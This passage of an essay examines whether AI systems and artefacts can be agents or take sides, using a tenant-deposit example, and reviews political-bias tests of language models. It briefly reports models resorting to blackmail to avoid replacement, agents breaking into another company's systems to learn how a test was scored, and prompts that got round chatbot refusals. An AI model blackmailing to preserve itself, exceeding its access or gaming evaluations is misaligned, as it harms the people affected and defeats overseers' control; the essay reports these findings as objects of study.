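5. planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its own progress;
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton compare agents by their profiles across these capacities rather than by a single score. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, though it has no real nervous system and cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust has a similarly limited profile. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva and the vacuum agents. A speck of dust in a draught may follow the same path as the vacuum, but nothing inside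 the dust organises its movement around a task.

The following table applies the four accounts to seven things. Several entries are judgement calls. The chatbot is a language model that only answers messages.

| | Standard theory | Intentional stance | Three criteria | Seven capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Not an agent | Adds nothing | Meets none at any useful level | None |
| Deposit spreadsheet | Not an agent | Adds nothing to reading the formula | Interactive only | Minimal: it represents a price and an age |
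| Simple thermostat | Not an agent | Works, but the wiring predicts just as well | Interactive only | Minimal: a fixed response to a signal |
| Robot vacuum | Usually not an agent | Useful | Meets all three, as its owner sees it | Low, but an agent |
| Chess program | Disputed | Very useful | Adaptable only if it learns from its games | High within chess |
| Chatbot | Disputed | Very useful | Interactive; the rest depends on the level | Rich representation, little initiative |
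| AI agent | Disputed | Very useful | Meets all three, as its user sees it | High on most, with goals mostly from outside |

No account counts the hammer or the spreadsheet as an agent, so the everyday comparison is right about those, but it is a poor guide to the lower half of the table. A chess program that never learns is the standard example for the intentional stance, yet it fails Floridi and Sanders's third criterion, which a vacuum cleaner meets. The last two rows may involve the same neural network, but on the two right-hand accounts, adding tools and a loop can turn a doubtful case into a fairly clear agent. On the standard theory, these additions help only if they supply intentions, so the question is whether a plan that the model writes at the first step and still follows at the thirtieth is an intention or just text that affects later text.

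### Whose goals are they?

Many people who object to calling a machine an agent would say that it pursues only the goals people give it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, make this case by comparing machines with bacteria. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, and constantly adjusts itself to stay alive. They count this as basic agency and do not think it requires consciousness. A machine-learning system, however, works within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", so they think its goal-directedness is more apparent than real.

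The bacterium did not choose its goals either. Natural selection favoured ancestors that swam towards food, and the bacterium inherited the mechanism. If a goal from an outside source cannot be a system's own, bacteria are not agents. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium is an agent because it has a stake in the outcome. It dies if it fails, whereas a thermostat is no worse off in a cold room. This is a better argument, and it fits their sympathy with enactivism, the view that cognition grows out of a living body's interactions with its surroundings. But a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and stinging still seems to be something the bee does, even though it doesn't help the bee survive.

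People also act on goals that others set. A taxi driver takes the destination from the passenger and chooses the route, and nobody infers that only the passenger is acting. Chai and Railton say that people mostly set the end goals of present AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. That is still a lot of freedom. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, made moves that no person had taught it, although its makers had fixed what counted as winning.

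Formosa and colleagues also define a more demanding notion, full autonomous agency, which requires someone to set their own goals, choose from a range of worthwhile options and critically revise their own values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit isn't directing his own life because he can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. They also compare AI systems with people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

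Both comparisons seem to count against denying agency altogether. The man in the pit acts when he drinks, and a woman raised to obey her husband acts when she obeys him, though both lack autonomy. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes intentional agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, from reflective agency, which adds the ability to endorse those states on reflection. So evidence that a system cannot reflect on its values is not evidence that it cannot pursue a goal.

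Formosa and colleagues also say that systems such as ChatGPT cannot learn from experience as it happens. This is a fair description of a chatbot whose parameters stay fixed after training, but it fits an AI agent less well, because an agent can save a note about what went wrong and read it before the next attempt. Whether this counts as learning is debatable, but it could under Floridi and Sanders's criteria if the observer sees only that the system now behaves differently in the same situation.

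### Does a random draw amount to a choice?

A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score *z*. Software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*/*T*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and then draws a word at random using those probabilities. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the probabilities are 60 percent for "400" and 40 percent for "800", and that both figures count as single words. The probability of "400" rises to about 69 percent at *T* = 0.5 and falls to about 55 percent at *T* = 2. If the software always picks the most likely word instead, the answer is 400 every time.

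Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation is not choice, and he is surely right. If the agency rolled a die to pick a formula, the die would not have chosen one. But the random draw is only the last step, and an engineer can switch it off without changing the model, so the draw can't show that a model does not choose. Keshet accepts that free will requires no randomness, only responsiveness to reasons and ownership of one's actions, so his case has to rest on what happens before the draw.

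Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can take on commitments, and that taking on commitments requires two things. First, the agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about something for the agent itself, without anybody having to interpret them. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is just faulty, because only its users treat the number as being about the temperature. Second, the agent must be able to regard an action as its own. Keshet argues that language models have neither capacity, because they reproduce statistical patterns in text.

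Part of his evidence is out of date as a general description of training. He says that models learn by predicting the next word of existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage. But in reinforcement learning, which companies now widely use for reasoning models and AI agents, the model samples its own attempts and training favours those that score well, so the results of its earlier outputs affect what it does later. This does not prove that the model's states mean anything to it, but it is inconsistent with the claim that the model has only copied other people's patterns.

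Keshet also replies too quickly to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not what it is made of. He answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the organisation between inputs and outputs, which may differ in two systems with the same outputs. A Dennettian would ask him how to tell intrinsic from derived intentionality without assuming from the start that people have the first and machines the second. Finally, his conclusion is about responsibility, but a dog that takes a sandwich from the table acts without being responsible.

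### Is there anything behind the text?

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche complained that people separate lightning from its flash, as if the lightning were a thing that did the flashing. Lins Costa (2026) applies this critique of language to AI in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, arguing that because sentences need subjects, people who describe a model's output end up describing something that intends, prefers or schemes. Freire and colleagues make a milder version of the point with the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", in which "says" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent.

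Lins Costa mainly criticizes a 2025 Anthropic study of what the company called "agentic misalignment". In simulations, models from several companies resorted to blackmail, in at least some cases, when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Engineers first used "agentic" to describe an architecture. Lins Costa objects that researchers who use the word assume agency and then "discover" it in their results. She also thinks that treating the model as a person affects the experiment itself. This is plausible, since a model given a name and a role will tend to continue in that role.

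However, grammar does not determine what people believe. English speakers say "it is raining" without supposing that anything does the raining. The objection that grammar leads us to imagine a doer also applies to "the clerk deducted 400 dollars", which has the same structure as a sentence about a machine doing so. Nietzsche would have accepted this, since he doubted the human doer as well. But someone who denies agency to machines and grants it to clerks needs a further argument.

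One way to test a sentence that describes something as an agent is to rewrite it without the agent and see what gets lost. "The lightning flashed" can become "there was an electrical discharge" without losing anything. But suppose an AI agent has to find the price of a tenant's carpet. The invoice is missing, so it searches the landlord's emails, then looks up the shop's catalogue. A description purely in terms of word probabilities could be complete, yet nobody could use it to guess that the agent will telephone the shop next. "It is trying to find the price" does allow that guess, so this description makes correct predictions even if it is a projection.

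The grammatical objection does expose a real uncertainty about which thing is the agent. When money leaves the agency's account, the candidates include the neural network, the network together with the loop and its notes, and the character in whose name the network writes. Thousands of copies may also be running at once. The question doesn't arise for the clerk, who has only one body.

### Designer, artefact and user

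Unlike most sceptics, Johnson thinks that computer systems have a kind of intentionality, because their designers set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. In her view, that makes them "moral entities", unlike sticks and stones. But she insists that they never act alone. Every action with a machine involves its designer, the machine and its user, and all three deserve moral scrutiny.

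Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows how it works. She thinks this changes nothing essential, because the program learns as its programmer set it up to learn. People who release such a program take a risk with consequences they can't foresee, and they should be careful.

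This is a persuasive account of why people remain answerable, but it does not require the claim that the program fails to act. If a man trains a dog to attack and lets it loose in a park, he is to blame for the bite, even though the dog did the biting. Johnson rules out machine agency for a different reason. She argues that an intention to act comes from the agent's freedom. Two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and a gun within reach, yet only one forms the intention and shoots. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious and says we have no way of knowing whether the unpredictability of computers is like it in the way that matters. If so, she should conclude that we do not know whether a computer could be a moral agent, but she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents.

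### Long tasks and aims that nobody set

Johnson wrote when programs did little that their users had not spelled out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, now measures how long a task these systems can complete unaided. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

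A horizon of 12 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, which is far from reliable. The model may work much faster than the person. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so there is no good figure for the strongest systems now in use.

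Running for a long time is not in itself a sign of agency either. A dishwasher runs for two hours without help, and a computer can calculate digits of pi for months. METR's tasks are different because a job that takes an expert a whole day usually involves obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. To finish it, a system has to notice that an approach has failed and try another. Finishing such a job is therefore good evidence of planning and self-monitoring, which Chai and Railton count as one capacity, and of independence, which they count as another. Someone who holds the standard theory can accept all of this and still ask whether any intention produced the behaviour.

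METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test was scored, an aim nobody had given them. Such behaviour makes it hard to maintain that a system can only carry out its instructions, but it does not show that the system has goals of its own. Training rewards high scores, and knowing how a test is scored helps to achieve them, so the agents may have come up with this aim as a way to reach a goal that still came from their makers.

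An experiment could help show whether an agent wants information about its scoring only as a means. Researchers could fix its score in advance, make sure it knows this, and watch whether it keeps investigating the scoring. If it stopped, that would suggest it had wanted the information only as a means. If it continued even though this hurt its work on the task, it would be harder to defend the explanation that it was only pursuing its makers' goal, though a habit left over from training could also explain the behavior. People also keep old habits without obviously ceasing to be agents, as when a retired taxi driver still scans the pavement for passengers.

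## Can a thing without convictions take a side?

When two people quarrel, bystanders often have to decide whom to support. *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) describes three ways of deciding. Bystanders can back the more powerful party, back a friend or relative, or judge what each party did and oppose the one who acted worse. In the deposit dispute, a neighbour might support the landlord because he owns half the street. The landlord's brother might support him out of loyalty, and a housing adviser might do so because she thinks people who ruin a carpet should pay for a new one.

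DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, explains that if everybody backs the powerful, the powerful learn that they can exploit everyone else. If everybody backs their friends, the two sides tend to be evenly matched and small quarrels grow into large ones. Judging the act avoids both problems as long as most bystanders share the same rules, because the bystanders then take the same side, and they don't always side with the same person. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgement evolved for this purpose. If you are alone on a desert island with a large man who threatens to kill you for your food, telling him that this is wrong is little use, but if fifty other people are there, saying so may bring dozens of them to your defence.

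The evidence for this theory is that people condemn acts such as lying even when they lead to a better outcome, which is odd if morality evolved to make people help one another. According to the theory, agreeing on a rule matters more than its content. A rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share can put opposite sides of the same dispute over food in the wrong, and either would keep the bystanders on the same side. The theory doesn't seem to explain why rules against killing one's neighbours are so common. DeScioli could reply that people push for the rules that benefit them, and that nearly everyone benefits from a rule against killing.

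The three strategies are familiar from ordinary life whether or not the evolutionary story is right. *Morality*, DeScioli's essay for the Center for Humans and Nature, gives the example of backing a boss against a co-worker. Someone who does that may privately think the boss is wrong. Barristers in England must generally accept a client whatever they think of the case, and they still take the client's side in court. So a lack of convictions doesn't by itself show that a thing can't take a side, although barristers, unlike spreadsheets, have aims of their own.

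### Four senses of taking a side

Someone who says that a thing takes the landlord's side may mean any of the following:

1. **Effect**: its results systematically favour the landlord.
2. **Design**: somebody built or chose it in order to favour the landlord.
3. **Pursuit**: it pursues a goal that represents the landlord's interest.
4. **Commitment**: it supports the landlord for reasons that it could defend or give up.

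Suppose an employee of the letting agency copies the full-replacement formula from a template for insurance claims without thinking about it. In one year the agency deals with fifty ruined carpets, whose ages are spread evenly between new and eight years. Full replacement charges tenants an average of 400 dollars more per carpet than remaining value would, so it moves about 20,000 dollars from tenants to landlords. Nobody intended this, but the formula favours landlords by effect. A formula with random errors, which overcharged some tenants and undercharged others, would be bad without favouring anybody.

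Full replacement favours landlords only when compared with remaining value. Compared with full replacement, remaining value favours tenants by the same amount, so a landlord could call it the tenants' formula. Judging which formula is biased and which is fair requires a standard for what tenants owe, but the two parties can agree on who gains from a switch without agreeing on that standard.

Suppose the landlord tries both formulas, sees that he does better with full replacement, and sends that file to the agency. It may be identical to the file the careless employee made, so the tenant would have to learn from emails or witnesses that its history was different. If the landlord instead means to favour himself but misplaces a decimal point, so that the sheet charges 80 dollars, the spreadsheet favours him by design but the tenant in effect.

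In the third variant, the agency gives a language model access to the lease and the email account and instructs it to recover as much for the landlord as the law allows. The model first claims 800 dollars. When the tenant replies that carpets wear out, it searches the check-in photographs for signs that the carpet was nearly new. It finds none and offers to settle for 600. The spreadsheet gives the same figure whatever the tenant writes, whereas the model adapts its approach to the tenant's reply while still pursuing the landlord's goal.

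Changing the landlord's interest is one way to test whether it guides the model. If the landlord mentions that he hopes to let three more flats to the tenant's employer, a system that tracks his interest should press the tenant less hard. The spreadsheet would still charge 800 dollars even if somebody typed the news into the next cell. If "landlord" is changed to "tenant" in the model's instructions, it will argue for 400 dollars or less. This shows how much its support depends on the instruction, but a barrister can also argue for a landlord one week and a tenant the next.

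The housing adviser is different because she thinks the landlord is right. He has to buy a carpet today because of the tenant. She can defend this view if challenged. If she learns that the landlord's insurer has already paid for a new carpet, she will probably change her mind, because her reason is gone. A model instructed to recover as much as possible might treat the insurance payment as an obstacle, or disclose it because the law requires that. It could do either without having thought that the landlord deserved the money.

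A language model that nobody has told to support either party is harder to classify. It might read both letters, answer that the landlord is right because he has to pay today, and reverse its answer when it hears about the insurance. It would then be behaving just as the adviser does, but it might only be agreeing with whatever answer the last message seemed to suggest. We could test this by giving it irrelevant news, such as that the landlord has bought a blue car, or by simply telling it with great confidence that it is wrong. If those messages change its answer as readily as the insurance does, it did not hold its answer for the reason it gave.

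### The neutrality thesis at its strongest

The neutrality thesis, that technology carries no values of its own, seems to rule out at least some of these senses. Its best-known academic defence is the philosopher Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. A bridge has no preferences, and nothing motivates it. If a racist architect designs a bridge to keep black people out, the design reflects the architect's values. Pitt also asks where in the bricks and pavement the values would be: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

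*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) adds examples that make the thesis attractive. Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. People have used dynamite to kill, although by most accounts its inventor, Alfred Nobel, did not intend that. If people can use the same object for opposite purposes, those purposes seem to belong to the people using it.

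The argument is strong in the case of the deposit. Anyone who knows that the formula produces 800 dollars, and that the landlord chose it for that reason, seems to know everything relevant. Adding that the spreadsheet itself is on his side gives the tenant no new information and may distract people from the landlord. The slogan in Pitt's title has the same appeal in American arguments about gun control, because it directs blame at somebody who can answer for a death. The argument is weaker for the careless formula, because the tenants lose money year after year even though no one chose the formula for that purpose.

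The thesis can also mean two different things, depending on whether talk of values "in" a technology is taken literally. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, note that most scholars do not take it literally. On the nonliteral reading, the thesis makes a claim about the world, that a design alone gives no reason to expect its results to align with any value. The deposit spreadsheet counts against the parallel claim that a design alone gives no reason to expect its results to favor any side. Anyone who reads the full-replacement formula can predict, before any tenant moves out, that landlords will do better under it than under remaining value.

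Such examples don't refute Pitt's own version, but only because he defines a value as an act of endorsing, which a spreadsheet cannot contain. Heyndels objects that a value is what people endorse, not the endorsing itself. Fairness, for example, is a value, and approving of fairness is an attitude towards it. This seems right about the word "value", and it reopens the question of whether a thing can be in line with a value or go against it.

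### Low bridges and tomato harvesters

The most famous reply to the neutrality thesis predates Pitt's defence. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes some two hundred low overpasses above the Long Island parkways that lead from New York City towards the coast. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, the official who built the parkways. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

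Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that the story about the bridges rested on two conversations Caro had decades later, with an engineer who had worked for Moses and with a regional planner. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries anyway, apparently with one exception, and raising the bridges would have been expensive. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads. Joerges did not clear Moses of prejudice, and in a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), he denied having set out to disprove Winner's account.

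Later measurements give Caro some support. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared twenty original bridges and overpasses on one of Moses's parkways with twenty on other parkways of the time. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that those on Moses's parkway were substantially lower. This fits the idea that Moses wanted to keep buses out for good, since a later official could easily lift a ban but would have to rebuild a bridge. But Moses might also have wanted to save money or liked the look of low bridges, so the measurements make the intention more plausible without proving it.

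Joerges's point about the ban weakens a claim about the bridges' effects more than one about their design. While the ban was in force, higher bridges would not have let any more buses through. The bridges may therefore have been designed to favour white car owners and still have made no difference to who reached the beach. Heyndels points out that under the neutrality thesis artefacts *cannot* embody values, so an imaginary parkway would refute the thesis just as well as a real one. But someone who accepts Pitt's definition will attribute the values to the builder in the imaginary case too.

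Winner's less famous examples are better evidence. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory. Unskilled workers could run them, but they produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then the machines had destroyed the union of skilled moulders, as he had intended. Their use in making castings does not by itself explain why he bought them or kept them so long.

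The mechanical tomato harvester shows that a technology can favor one side without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. But it cost more than 50,000 dollars, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. He compared such cases to a stacked deck, in which some players are bound to get a better hand.

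A baseline is also harder to choose for the harvester than for the carpet. The harvester's effect on small growers depended on its price, their access to credit and the size of their farms. With cheap loans or shared machines, it might have hurt them much less. A defender of neutrality can fairly say that the harvester favoured large growers only in the circumstances that existed. The full-replacement formula depends far less on circumstances, because it charges more than the remaining value for every used carpet.

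### Function and intention

Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel, two philosophers of technology, offer a stricter account of how a design can embody a value. As Heyndels explains, their account depends on the function the designer intended. Engineers build sea dikes to protect people from floods, so a dike can embody safety in a way that a sandbank in the same place does not. On this account the landlord's spreadsheet could embody a bias, but the careless employee's could not, because nobody intended its effect. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, objected that if only the designer's intention counts, an artefact keeps its original value however people later use it.

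Heyndels also appeals to function, but more broadly. He first argues that Pitt is wrong to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. Nobody could tell from a complete list of a hammer's masses and shapes whether it was broken, because "broken" means that it fails to do what it is for. Engineers cannot describe their products without saying what the products are for, and what an artefact is for depends on what people intend. Heyndels then answers Klenk by counting users' purposes as well as designers', and he adds functions that nobody intended. For example, a camera that follows white faces but loses black ones can contribute to inequality even if its makers meant well.

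He also thinks people can discover all this by ordinary research. Historians read letters to find out why somebody built a bridge, and sociologists collect data on whom a product fails. He argues that if people can find functions this way, they can also find values, and that Pitt's question about colour and weight is therefore irrelevant.

The last step is less secure than the others. Two people can agree that a city bench has spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and still disagree about whether this is cruel or sensible. Research alone can't settle that disagreement, but it can establish that the bench works against people who need somewhere to sleep, and that somebody meant it to. Because we can tell whom a thing favours before deciding whether it should, questions about sides are easier to answer than questions about values.

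### Agents that rank their options

Swoboda and Lauwaert think AI gives a new reason to reject the neutrality thesis, which they draw from Pitt's own definition of having values. If having values means ranking states of affairs and acting to bring about the preferred ones, then bridges and razors have no values, but a program that pursues goals may. They do not count a cash machine as having values, because it shows customers the right balance only by following instructions, and nothing in it represents honesty. An artificial agent, however, can have a model of morality that ranks the options before it acts.

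They discuss two ways of adding such a model. The first is an "artificial conscience", a second model that has learned from people's intuitive judgements to score how immoral an action is. In their example, putting an expensive book back on the shelf scores −1 and smuggling it out of the shop scores +2, and a higher score lowers the reward that the agent expects. Suppose for simplicity that the program subtracts the score from the expected reward. If the agent expects 5 points for smuggling the book and 4 for returning it, the totals are 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5, so it returns the book. If it expects 8 points for smuggling, that total is 6 and it steals the book. The second way is to give a language model instructions such as to be kind and not to lie.

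Pan and colleagues labelled the wrongs that a player can commit in 134 text adventure games. In ten categories of wrong, their 2023 experiments found that an agent with an artificial conscience did better than the same agent without one, but it did worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 also behaved better with ethical instructions, except that it deceived slightly more. It behaved best when the researchers also told it not to care about winning achievements in the game.

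These results show that a representation of moral considerations can change what an agent does. They fit less well with one of the paper's tests for rejecting neutrality, whether we can reasonably predict that a system's output will be in line with a moral value. The cash machine passes that test easily. Either it embodies honesty after all, or predictability isn't enough to reject neutrality and the argument depends entirely on the internal model.

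Of the four senses, the argument supports pursuit. A moral model ranks options by honesty or fairness, and the same machinery could rank them by the landlord's income. An agent with that ranking would take his side much as the model with the agency's instructions does. An agent that ranks by fairness need not take any party's side, although it may well end up charging the tenant 400 dollars. The experiments do not show commitment, because the researchers could remove the conscience or rewrite the instructions, and no agent had to defend its ranking or had the chance to give it up for a better reason. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim otherwise, and they stop short of calling their agents "full ethical agents" in Moor's sense because they think it very uncertain whether AI could have consciousness, beliefs or desires.

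### What each sense requires

| Sense | Deposit case | Must the thing be an agent? | Must it understand anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The careless formula | No | No |
| Design | The formula that the landlord chose | No, but whoever chose it must be | No |
| Pursuit | The model with instructions to act for the landlord | Yes, at least in the sense in which a robot vacuum is one | It must track what serves the landlord, but needs no grasp of right and wrong |
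| Commitment | The adviser who thinks the landlord is right | Yes | Yes, it must grasp its reasons |

Some people will want to reserve the verb "take" for the last two rows and say that a formula only "favours" a party. That usage is reasonable, and it doesn't weaken the tenant's complaint about the money.

The entry for agency under pursuit depends on which theory of action is right. Someone who thinks that action requires mental states, and that language models have none, will say that the model only behaves as if it were pursuing the landlord's interest. That view leaves only the agency's intention and the model's effects. It is consistent, but it gives the tenant no reason to expect the model to be less persistent in the next email.

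Commitment requires understanding, but not necessarily moral understanding. The neighbour who backs the landlord because he hopes for a lower rent has a reason, can state it, and will change sides if the landlord sells his houses. He may never have asked who is right about the carpet. A lack of moral understanding therefore rules out only one kind of commitment, supporting a party because it is in the right.

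## Do language models keep to a side?

Suppose someone asks a language model about the ruined carpet a hundred times, without telling it to support either party, and it awards the landlord 800 dollars in eighty of its answers. The model leans towards the landlord, but the count doesn't show that it holds a position on the dispute, because a loaded die also lands on the same face most of the time.

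People who hold a position usually stick to it when someone rewords the question, translates it, or insists on the opposite without giving a reason. They also tend to act on it, so a clerk who believes in charging for remaining value won't normally bill a tenant for full replacement. Stability is not enough, since the deposit spreadsheet is perfectly stable. The answer should also change when a relevant fact does, such as when the landlord's insurer pays for a new carpet. People can also hold positions without being perfectly stable. In American surveys, many more people want higher spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", but this doesn't show that Americans have no political views.

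### The companies' own tests

AI companies have reasons to want good results on political tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to its political neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed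 little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers are not about politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how common bias is in political conversations.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports on a test of 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A model loses marks if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66).

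Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows consistency, but both graders could miss the same problems. They differed over Llama 4, where, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The test used single short requests, so it can't show what happens when a user argues back.

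Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, also used pairs, but the models scored much lower. They asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. A grader then compared the two answers using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and loaded emphasis. In one example, a model wrote a long attack on Christianity but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements. On consistency of tone, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 41, GPT-5.5 38 and Grok 4.3 25.

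Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it acceptable. The bias, if it is one, appears when we compare the two. But a difference in tone is a fault only if the subjects deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so an honest critic wouldn't write the same essay about both. The gap between 94 and 38 percent is therefore partly due to how much difference each grader tolerated, and partly to the models and the prompts.

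Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat such pairs alike. Training on about 500 prompts for tone and another 500 for helpfulness raised its consistency of tone from 21 to 62 percent. A lean that changes after so little training may not be very deep, although brief persuasion sometimes changes people's firmly held opinions too.

Training also affects what a model says about itself. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on statements such as "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion" on topics like abortion. A Claude model that tells a user it takes no side is doing what its training rewarded. We have to look at what it writes for each side to find out whether it treats them alike.

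### Rewording, translation and assigned roles

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's political scores depend on how researchers ask the questions. They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people from −10 to +10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). They gave it to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of settings such as language, wording, answer format and order of options.

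Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but their exact positions varied. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and making the model write out its reasons before choosing an option also changed the result. Always taking the model's most likely answer doesn't solve the problem, because small changes of wording then have a larger effect.

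A score near zero is especially easy to misread because a model can get one by answering moderately, by giving strong answers that cancel out, or by picking options regardless of what the statements mean. Debevc and colleagues therefore counted the share of answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which would be 50 percent by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored about 50 percent, so its central score shows only that it was hardly responding to the content. The largest Gemma model scored 71 percent on the economic statements.

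They then told the models to answer in political roles. When the largest Gemma model answered as a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61 to 21 percent. The share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 percent, so its answers became much milder but leaned left nearly as often. When the models other than the smallest were told to answer as left-wing authoritarians, 74 percent of their economic answers were left-wing, but only 48 percent of their social answers were authoritarian, which is about chance. Models can adopt some political roles far more easily than others. Their usual lean may be one reason, though the results don't establish the cause.

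In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), researchers had models vote for or against real parliamentary motions and then rephrased the instructions. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes and larger ones rarely did, but the overall political pattern stayed the same. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of the question affected how strongly models favoured or disfavoured politicians, countries and companies, but not the direction of the bias. A model's general lean therefore seems more stable than its answer to any one question.

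A model's answers to a questionnaire are still a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Debevc and colleagues also gave models political roles and had them decide whether messages were hate speech. The role affected their decisions less than the model's size and the group the message was about did.

### Free writing and forced choices

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in 2026, researchers had six models write about 107 political issues across 77 kinds of task, from analyses to social media posts. The models wrote just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, issue and task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed clearly from the other models on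 migration, crime and gender.

An American study from the same year found that two models sided strongly with opposite parties. The design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked the models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent. The researchers used the interface meant for software developers. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to answer the same question, but Parikh said that simple prompts got round the refusals and produced largely matching recommendations.

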